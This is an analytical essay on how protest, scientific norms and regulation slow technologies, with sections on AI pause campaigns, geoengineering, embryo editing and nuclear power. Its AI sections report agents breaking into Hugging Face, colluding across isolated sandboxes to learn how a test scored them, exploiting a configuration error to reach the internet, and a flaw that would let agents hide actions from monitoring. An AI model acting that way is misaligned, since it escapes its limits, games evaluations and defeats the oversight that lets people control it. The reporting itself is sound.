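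Opponents also need a venue that already has authority over the technology. Every American reactor needed a licence, and critics could intervene in the licensing hearings. A company generally needs no licence to train an AI model, so opponents have no licensing hearing at which to object.

### Whether protest changes opinion or votes

Researchers can't measure the effect of protests just by comparing places that had large ones with places that had small ones, because people protest more where opinion is already moving their way. Several studies use the weather to solve this problem. Rain on the day of a protest keeps people at home but should not otherwise affect a county's politics. Any later political difference between counties where it rained that day and counties with similar climates where it stayed dry is therefore probably due to turnout.

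*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Where it stayed dry, more people attended, the local movement was stronger afterwards and residents' views became more conservative. Republicans also won an estimated 7 to 14 more votes in the 2010 congressional elections for each additional protester. Members of Congress from districts with large rallies voted more conservatively too.

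*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent protests. But using rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, Wasow estimated that violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election. News coverage helps explain the difference, because newspapers wrote about rights when the police attacked peaceful marchers, but about crime and disorder when protesters were violent.

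Recent American protests seem to have done much less. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) examines 14 movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration, the environment and women's rights. It tracks Twitter posts, Google searches and frequent opinion surveys before and after each movement began, and compares areas with more and less protest. The protests caused a great deal of online activity, but only the Black Lives Matter protests after the killing of George Floyd changed opinion and increased the Democratic vote. The estimated effects of the others were close to zero, and precise enough to make large effects unlikely.

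A weakness in the rainfall studies may account for some of the gap. *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon, 2024) lists nearly 200 variables that researchers had linked to the weather. If rain also affects people's mood or the news they see, part of the apparent effect of protest comes from those changes. Gethin and Pons also covered many movements, whereas the two rainfall studies each studied a famous one, and movements become famous partly because they succeed.

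The movements also differed. The Tea Party rallies helped build local groups that worked within the Republican Party for the next 18 months. Many of the recent movements had no stable leadership, and Americans were already divided by party on guns and immigration. Opinion about AI is less settled, so protest might change it more, though no study of this quality has tested that.

If the Tea Party ratio did apply in Britain, a march of 300 people would bring 2,100 to 4,200 votes, spread over many constituencies. A small march is therefore unlikely to worry a government through its effect on votes. Attention is a more realistic aim, and even the unsuccessful movements in Gethin and Pons's study gained it. According to Baumgartner and Jones, attention can open new venues without changing anyone's opinion, if public opinion already favours the movement.

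### The campaign to pause advanced AI

PauseAI, the best-known group of this kind, began in the Netherlands in 2023 and now has national groups in 17 countries. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation.) It wants a global pause in developing the most capable systems. The group's Czech branch gives details in Lupa.cz's *Musíme omezit nové algoritmy, výrobu čipů a regulovat výpočetní výkon*. An international agency, similar to the one for nuclear energy, would approve new language models and license large training runs, or block any model more powerful than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. PauseAI would also limit the publication of breakthrough algorithms and consider restricting chip manufacturing.

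Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, began with a narrower demand. According to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), the group asks the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if every other major company credibly does the same. No company would fall behind its rivals by pausing, but each could agree and then wait indefinitely for the others. Under the plan described in Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, existing systems would stay in use, and researchers would move to safety work and narrower applications.

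A film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion set up the British group Pull The Plug at the end of 2025. In its *About Us*, the group calls on the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI. The group leaves the outcome open and describes itself as neither against technology nor anti-AI.

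The campaigns have taken these demands to legislators, a city government and national leaders. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports that ControlAI, which lobbies legislators directly, claims the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians for stronger safeguards on advanced AI. In September protesters in San Francisco asked the mayor and the city's Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). In November they asked the American and Chinese leaders to negotiate a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, according to an Agence France-Presse report in enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*. The American and Chinese governments have far more power over the companies than a city does, but a few hundred marchers have far less influence over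 those governments than over a city's. Donald Trump has said that he wants AI companies to police themselves, so the White House is an unpromising target for now.

The groups have very little money. PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026, when it had funds only until October. Anthropic, one of the companies it wants to restrain, raised about $81 billion, roughly 135,000 times as much, when it listed on the stock market in November, according to Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026). Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots groups have received much less funding than other kinds of AI safety work. Gates once founded such a group, and nobody has independently checked what the groups in the survey say about themselves, but the sums make the general point hard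 to dispute.

Some of the money comes from people in the technology industry. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a republished Guardian article, reports that an anonymous funder who works in AI backs Pull The Plug and that technology insiders fund several similar campaigns. Insiders who fear the technology have an obvious reason to donate, but relying on them could expose a campaign to a sudden loss of funds and to accusations that it serves one company against another.

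In February 2026 PauseAI and Pull The Plug marched together through London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a crowd that included children's book illustrators, people worried about data centres and a computer scientist who said he "wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity". The marchers whom the reporter asked had not been following that week's widely reported dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The organisers had evidently reached people other than the usual AI specialists. Members of such a broad coalition might accept different concessions. A copyright settlement, for example, could satisfy the illustrators without addressing the computer scientist's concern about extinction.

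### The Hugging Face incident as a trigger event

In July 2026 the campaign got the kind of event it had been preparing for. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), some of them broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them.

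The Hugging Face break-in met only some of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. It was sudden and suggested that worse could follow. But the direct victim was a technology company, nobody was hurt, and the public learned of it in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI traced it to its own agents several days later, and METR's account of the agents' cooperation came out more than a month after the attack.

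Established groups were able to use the summer's incidents. In August, WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition from an organisation that campaigns on many issues, cited them and asked the European Union to lead efforts towards a temporary pause. Formosa Deportiva reports that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the break-in.

A much larger jump followed in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". PauseAI gained 681 volunteers that week, nearly 14 times the weekly rate before July. It also organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin. It could react so quickly because it already had committed volunteers. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles one of those behind an emergency protest after the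 resignation, an astrophysics student who had already paused her degree to work against the danger.

One person's blunt warning apparently recruited more people than 700 misbehaving agents did. But Coxon resigned after two months of alarming news, and the heads of the large AI companies were also issuing warnings around the same time. The July incident may have made people ready to believe him.

Turnout at protests is a better test of commitment than sign-ups, which take a minute. Berliner Zeitung's *„Das könnte das Ende der Menschheit sein“* reports that PauseAI counted protests in 17 cities across six countries on 14 November. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) lists 15 local groups in Germany and an appeal backed by 153 professors. PauseAI's British branch marched through London again on 21 November, and Anews put that crowd in the hundreds. The table gives the estimates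 for individual protests in 2026.

| Date | City | Estimated turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | 300 at peak, 500 over the day | Transformer |
| March | San Francisco | nearly 200 | Financial Express, from the organiser |
| 11 July | San Francisco | over 200, or about 400 | Hindustan Times; Financial Express |
| 31 August | Prague | a few dozen at most | Lupa.cz |
| September | Berlin | about 30 | Berliner Zeitung |
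| 17 September | San Francisco | dozens | Africanews |
| 1 November | Berlin | about 90 | PauseAI Deutschland |
| 14 November | San Francisco | about 150 | enikos.gr |
| 19 November | New York | about 30 | Elbadil |
| 19 November | San Francisco | about 90 | Elbadil |
| 21 November | London | hundreds | Anews |

San Francisco's largest march was on 11 July, before anyone outside the companies knew of the break-in. The September protest there was on a working day, but the one on Saturday 14 November also drew fewer people than July's. Berlin's turnout tripled from a very low base. London's is hard to compare with February's, because "hundreds" could mean more or fewer people. PauseAI's British branch organised the November march in London, whereas the February one was a joint effort, so matching February's turnout would be a modest gain. Pull The Plug has announced a separate march for 5 December.

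The summer's events brought many new volunteers, but protests have not clearly grown, and there is no sign that participation has crossed the mobilisation threshold. For comparison, Dnews' *Λονδίνο* reports that police first estimated the crowd at a London march against the far right in March 2026 at more than 50,000, while organisers estimated half a million. Even the lower figure is at least 100 times the size of any march against AI.

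### Wide concern and small protests

The crowds are much smaller than opinion polls would suggest. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 50 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, found in October 2025 that 64 percent wanted superhuman AI to be developed only once it was proven safe and controllable, or never. Five percent favoured fast development without regulation.

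Public support depends somewhat on what a movement demands. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US Public Opinion of AI Policy and Risk*, estimated that 51 percent of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25 percent would oppose it. When they asked whether the government should regulate AI much as it regulates medicines, 70 percent agreed. A campaign for regulation might therefore find more supporters than a campaign for a pause, though perhaps less devoted ones.

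Activists attribute the small crowds mainly to a lack of organisation and hope. They think people are worried but believe nothing can stop AI, or assume their worries are unusual and keep quiet. PauseAI says volunteers are arriving faster than it can find work for them. Joseph Miller, who runs its British branch, told the Guardian that handing out leaflets in Brixton had never been so easy, with people coming up to talk every few minutes. If the activists are right, funding organisers would get more of the people who are already worried to take part.

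Sceptics think that public concern about AI is too weak to make people protest. The rally in Prague on 31 August was a rough test of this, because the organisers had hoped for at least 500 people. Lupa.cz's reporter suggested that Czechs care more about expensive housing and other living costs, and rarely protest over digital technology. A poll on whether people worry about AI doesn't measure whether they worry about it more than about their rent. Many people who worry about AI also use it every day, so they have something to lose from a pause.

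Each explanation has some evidence. The Prague speeches were so badly prepared that part of the audience left, which is a failure of organisation. San Francisco fits the activists' view less well. Its organisers are experienced and few cities can have more people who understand the technology, yet turnout still fell after AI's most alarming summer so far. Hidden opinions are also unlikely to be the main obstacle, because published polls show that most people are critical of AI. The sceptics therefore seem to explain 2026 better so far. But budgets have been so small that nobody has yet tested what well-funded organising could achieve.

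Direct action may also attract attention, but it carries the risk that Wasow measured. In April a protester threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and in September vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI, calls even the disruptive tactics of some climate groups "extremely counterproductive" because they help companies present the whole movement as criminal. His group cannot prevent strangers from acting in its name, and such attacks become more likely as a cause attracts more people.

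Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a 100-year-old rural conservation charity best known for defending green belt land, expanded its list of supporters from 400 to 4,000 as developers planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland. This was the fastest growth that Formosa Deportiva reports. The charity already had staff and a reputation when the issue arose, and its supporters could object to a particular building near their homes.

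## How scientists and employees hold a technology back

The owners of an established technology can usually ignore a few hundred critics. Critics are harder to ignore when a technology is new, because they may include most of the people who know how to build it.

Early in a technology's development, perhaps a few dozen people can do the work, so ten refusals may be enough to stop a project. Funders and officials who can't judge the science themselves ask these same people whether it is sound. Abandoning the project also disrupts little, since nobody's job or power supply depends on the result yet.

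AI Impacts argues that individual scientists can have a lot of influence over whether a technology is held back. Scientific communities are small, and one prestigious member can change what the others consider respectable. Politicians and the public then defer to what they take to be the scientific view, which may differ from what most scientists believe. Scientists also work across borders, so a norm among them can restrain a technology in many countries at once. Italy's ban on nuclear power, by contrast, did not stop France from building reactors.

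### The taboo on solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight into space, usually with particles released in the stratosphere. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko proposed it in 1974. For the next three decades most climate scientists avoided the subject, largely because they feared the promise of a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

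In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for research on the ozone layer, argued in the journal *Climatic Change* that scientists should study geoengineering. AI Impacts credits the editor of a major climate journal with breaking the taboo on the subject, and reports that the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold two years later. The science had barely changed, so many researchers had probably been interested but unwilling to go first, like the silent opponents in Kuran's model. Growing alarm about warming may also have contributed, and a twentyfold rise is easier when there are very few papers to begin with.

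Scientists could now write about geoengineering, but testing it outdoors was harder. The best-known attempt was Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. Its founders, David Keith and Frank Keutsch, wanted a balloon to release up to about two kilograms of particles and then fly back through the plume. According to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, the purpose was to measure how the particles behave in the stratosphere. In 2019 Harvard appointed an outside committee to advise on the project.

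The team planned its first flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021. According to *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021), the flight would only have tested whether the balloon could carry the equipment for a later release. In February the president of the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, objected in a letter. The Harvard Crimson reported that leaders of three Swedish environmental groups also opposed the project. At the end of March the advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until it had consulted people in Sweden, and Keutsch's research group agreed.

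The balloon had never flown when Harvard announced the project's cancellation in March 2024, ten years after the researchers first had the idea, according to Frumkin and Peng.

Campaigners took credit for the decision. Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024) attributes it to years of international pressure, and the Indigenous Environmental Network (2024) traces its own resistance back to 2017. Keutsch, however, told the news service E&E in an email quoted by Scientific American that it was time to focus on other research, and that the field had grown considerably in the meantime. Both accounts could be true. The committee never banned the experiment, but three years after the Saami Council's letter the team still had no approval to fly, and Keutsch, who had other research to pursue, had good reason to give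 up.

The Saami Council had no authority over Harvard. Its letter was effective because Harvard had already appointed a committee whose advice the researchers had promised to consider, and the committee took the objection seriously. Members of that committee later argued for a different system in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), which recommends standardised or centralised rules, set before a project starts, to lessen such tensions.

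### How blocked research keeps a technology unproven

Opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, and while they succeed in blocking experiments, nobody can. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can last indefinitely. Suppose officials think there is an 80 percent chance that a method is safe, and will permit outdoor releases only above 95 percent. A small test would go well 95 percent of the time if the method is safe and 30 percent of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the method is safe after one good test is

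(0.95 × 0.80) / (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20) ≈ 93 percent

A second good test result would raise the officials' estimate that the method is safe to about 98 percent, which would satisfy them. But their rule forbids even the first test, so the estimate stays at 80 percent no matter how safe the method is. The same rule would protect everyone from a dangerous method, and nobody could tell whether it had blocked a safe method or a dangerous one.

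Researchers can partly escape this loop by studying computer models and volcanic eruptions. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so.

The loop also explains only some of the opposition. The 2021 flight would have released no particles. Its opponents objected to what the flight might lead to, and data from small tests would not answer that objection.

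### Geoengineering outside the universities

The scientists' norm has less influence over people who don't need other scientists' approval. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset their emissions. In 2022 it released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking any committee. Mexico's government responded in January 2023 by announcing a ban on such experiments. Stardust, an American-Israeli company that is developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025.

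Publicly funded research has also recovered somewhat. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments.

Opposition has spread to people who have little in common with the Saami Council. Tennessee banned the release of substances to alter the weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida followed in 2025. Some supporters of these laws believe in "chemtrails", the false theory that aircraft trails are part of a secret spraying programme.

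Harvard's researchers had published their plans and accepted outside advice before they stopped, while the companies continue and disclose less. SCoPEx's opponents removed a competitor that published its results, but that doesn't mean they created the private industry, since warming gives investors their own reasons for interest.

### Review boards and embryo editing

A norm is harder to evade when somebody can refuse permission. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or drug, which can be faster than waiting for participants to catch the disease by chance. Researchers ran at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018, according to AI Impacts, while covid alone led to about 6,000 clinical trials of treatments and vaccines. The first challenge trial of a covid vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

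In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve research on people before it starts. Congress established this system in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Boards have the same incentive to refuse as other regulators, since the public blames them if a volunteer dies, but people who die because a vaccine arrives a month late never learn that a board refused a trial. A cautious board will therefore reject some trials that would save many more lives than they risk.

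AI Impacts gives very different estimates of how many lives were lost by not using challenge trials to speed up covid vaccines. Its summary of the cases mentions many thousands, while its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the number at 100,000 to a million. Both estimates depend on how much sooner a challenge trial would have brought vaccines to the public, which nobody knows. Factories also needed time to make the doses.

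The norm against starting pregnancies with edited human embryos began among scientists and gained legal backing in many countries. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, his university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering clinical trials of such embryo editing since late 2015.

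The reaction to He Jiankui's experiment shows that others can restore a norm after one determined researcher breaks it. But few people had money at stake in edited babies at the time, and parents who want to avoid a genetic disease can often screen embryos instead. American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025, so the norm may soon be harder to maintain.

### The employees' letter

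AI companies already have customers, investors and thousands of staff, so a norm among AI researchers has much more to overcome. In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Such tools might include ways to check what other companies are training.

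The signatories included leaders of the AI companies. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior staff from Meta and Google DeepMind. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all employees at such companies. That would mean a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

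As the same blogger points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter requested preparations for a possible slowdown and left open whether one was needed yet. It attracted so many names partly because people who disagreed about the danger could all sign. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, much as Kuran's theory would suggest.

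Wang's 8 to 10 percent is well below the 25 percent that overturned a convention in Centola's experiment, although some signatories are senior enough to have disproportionate influence. A bigger difference is commitment, because Centola's confederates never went back to the old name, whereas the signatories promised nothing and went on building AI. Their employers could endorse the letter without giving anything up. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter and that Meta declined to comment.

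### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, Amodei went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

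He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' help, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf argued that the industry should not police itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he noted that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay Anthropic's stock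 market listing. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors can rely on the threat of government penalties.

The first evaluators have been useful, though their access is limited. In October the non-profits METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI redacted some of what METR could publish, and that Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes the design of its models.

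### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the Hugging Face break-in. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it first halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, and the company's later post *Path to Astra* gives 28 August as the restart date.

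OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The break-in best explains the first stop, which apparently came before the employees' letter. Employees and public attention may have influenced how long the later restrictions lasted, but OpenAI's stated reasons are enough to explain those restrictions.

OpenAI's next pause had an even clearer cause, a research model that exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause it had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and they found several previously unknown flaws.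 OpenAI has also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as it confirmed in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Holding back the model may cost the company more than the 11-day pause did, because it gives up sales.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, so its own failures again seem the most likely cause of the halt and the pause.

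Anthropic's autumn delay is harder to explain. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from improving the models to safety work. Anthropic kept selling its existing products.

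Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic could see the original schedule or can check when training starts. It also found the delay in Anthropic's 26 October prospectus, which told investors that the company wanted to protect the model from theft. This makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity, since false statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. The November protests came too late to cause the delay.

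Anthropic's leaders had signed the July letter, so the norm among AI researchers may have contributed to the autumn delay. Security and the approaching listing are also plausible motives, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. The delay doesn't seem to have cost the company much so far. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

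ABC News also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old rate.

### Whether such norms can work in a rich industry

AI Impacts doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering could hold back AI, because so many people have already built careers in the field. Competition adds to the problem. If each of n companies independently holds back with probability h, then

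chance that all hold back = hⁿ

If five companies each have an 80 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is about 33 percent. If each company's chance is 95 percent, the chance that all five hold back rises to 77 percent, but with 20 such companies it falls to 36 percent. These figures assume that companies decide independently, but real companies watch one another. One company's restraint might encourage the others to hold back or give them an opportunity to overtake it.

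In his November essay, Amodei describes encouraging rivals to adopt safety practices by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says rivals almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits mention it. His account is self-interested, but the mechanism is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce. The effect would weaken if AI took over much of their work, which the letter's signatories think could happen soon.

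Employees can also lose their jobs. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that they fear the company's messages about the case have made colleagues less willing to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the facts, an employee who doesn't know what is allowed may keep quiet, leaving colleagues unable to see how many agree.

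The drug industry offers some evidence that a norm can restrain companies even when breaking it would be profitable. Vaccine makers are large and profitable, yet AI Impacts expects that Pfizer would have lost its standing in medicine, and perhaps its business, if it had broken the rules by infecting volunteers. The financial incentive to do so may have been weak, because a two-month delay would barely have changed demand for covid vaccines. Still, review boards could stop a trial before it began, however much the company stood to gain.

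No outside body has comparable power over the training of AI models in the United States. METR can examine Anthropic's work, but Anthropic decides whether to continue. Amodei now wants legislation that would require testing and create a power to block unsafe models. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects even a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that this is an argument against a unilateral pause, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everyone.

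## How regulation and delay raise costs: nuclear power

Few nuclear engineers refused to build reactors, so opponents of nuclear power had to work from outside the industry. A reactor needs a site, a licence and years of borrowing, and opponents learned to make all of these harder to get. In a few countries they won a ban. In the United States nuclear power stayed legal, but reactors became so expensive that utilities stopped ordering them. Researchers still disagree about how much the movement contributed to this.

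### From local protests to national bans

One of the first campaigns to stop a nuclear plant took place at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. Residents and conservationists first opposed the plant to protect a scenic headland and a fishing harbour, and later learned how close the site was to the San Andreas Fault. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, had already dug a deep pit for the reactor when a geologist found a smaller fault running through it. Staff of the Atomic Energy Commission advised against the site in October 1964, and the company cancelled the plant within days.

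The local campaign at Bodega Bay exposed a real gap in the safety rules, and filling it made plants far from California more expensive. According to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), designers had not considered earthquakes before Bodega Bay, and later analysis showed that the danger was much more widespread than anyone had thought.

In West Germany the movement grew out of Wyhl, a village near the French border where winegrowers feared that vapour from a planned nuclear plant's cooling towers would block sunlight and damage their grapes. In February 1975, a day after construction began, several hundred people occupied the site. Police removed them, but about 28,000 people came that weekend, and protesters took the site back and held it for months. A court withdrew the building permit in 1977, and the utility never built the plant.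 Conservative farmers had worked with left-wing students from nearby Freiburg. Campaigners copied the occupation at other German sites, and some of them helped found the Green Party in 1980.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 released little radiation, but it gave American opponents a new way to block plants. Regulators began to require an evacuation plan for the area around each reactor and expected local governments to help. Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* listed the Shoreham plant near New York as one of the industry's rare successes because its owner had completed it, after 12 years and $4.2 billion. But the surrounding county had decided in 1983 that people could not evacuate Long Island safely, and it refused to take part in a plan. The state agreed with the owner in 1989 to close Shoreham, which had never sold any power commercially.

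In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and contaminated much of Europe. Italian campaigners collected enough signatures to force a referendum, held in November 1987. Its three questions concerned the government's power to impose sites on towns, payments to towns that accepted plants, and the state utility's involvement in nuclear projects abroad. None asked whether to close the country's reactors. Large majorities voted against the industry on all three questions, and the government treated this as a rejection of nuclear power in general. By 1990 it had closed every remaining plant.

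Germany took longer to give up nuclear power. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase it out gradually, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. In March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days Merkel took Germany's oldest reactors off the grid. Two weeks after the tsunami, the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, the state that contains Wyhl. That summer parliament voted to close the rest of the country's 17 reactors by the end of 2022, and the last three closed in April 2023.

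France kept its reactors after the same accidents. After the oil shock of 1973, its government committed the national utility to a huge building programme, and by 1989 nuclear power supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. France had large protests too, including a 1977 march by tens of thousands of people on the site of an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville, where a police grenade killed a demonstrator. But opponents had few ways to block a plant, because the state owned the utility, parliament had little say in the programme, and courts rarely stopped construction. They did win at Plogoff, in Brittany, where a new president cancelled a planned plant in 1981.

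### How delay makes a plant more expensive

American opponents had more opportunities to delay plants. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to review the environmental effects of every plant it licensed. The number of official safety guides to acceptable design and construction also rose, from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

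Many new rules applied to plants that were already half built. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* calls this the best-documented cause of rising costs in the United States. Crews sometimes had to remove finished work, which disturbed the systems around it. At Diablo Canyon in California, workers who found one component in the way of another had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing before moving it. This happened thousands of times. In a 1980 survey cited by the Institute for Progress, workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for tools and materials, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and almost 6 hours to redoing work. The minimum time to build a plant rose from four years in the late 1960s to eight in the mid-1970s.

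Meanwhile the utility pays interest on a plant that earns nothing. Suppose it borrows $1 billion at the end of each year for five years, at 10 percent interest. When construction ends, it owes

1.1⁴ + 1.1³ + 1.1² + 1.1 + 1 ≈ $6.1 billion

If hearings or new rules then keep the plant closed for three years, the debt becomes

6.1 × 1.1³ ≈ $8.1 billion

The delay adds $2 billion even if it requires no extra construction. In its first year, it costs about $50 million a month, far more than opponents would spend on lawyers. A movement can therefore lose every hearing and still make a plant uneconomic if the hearings take long enough.

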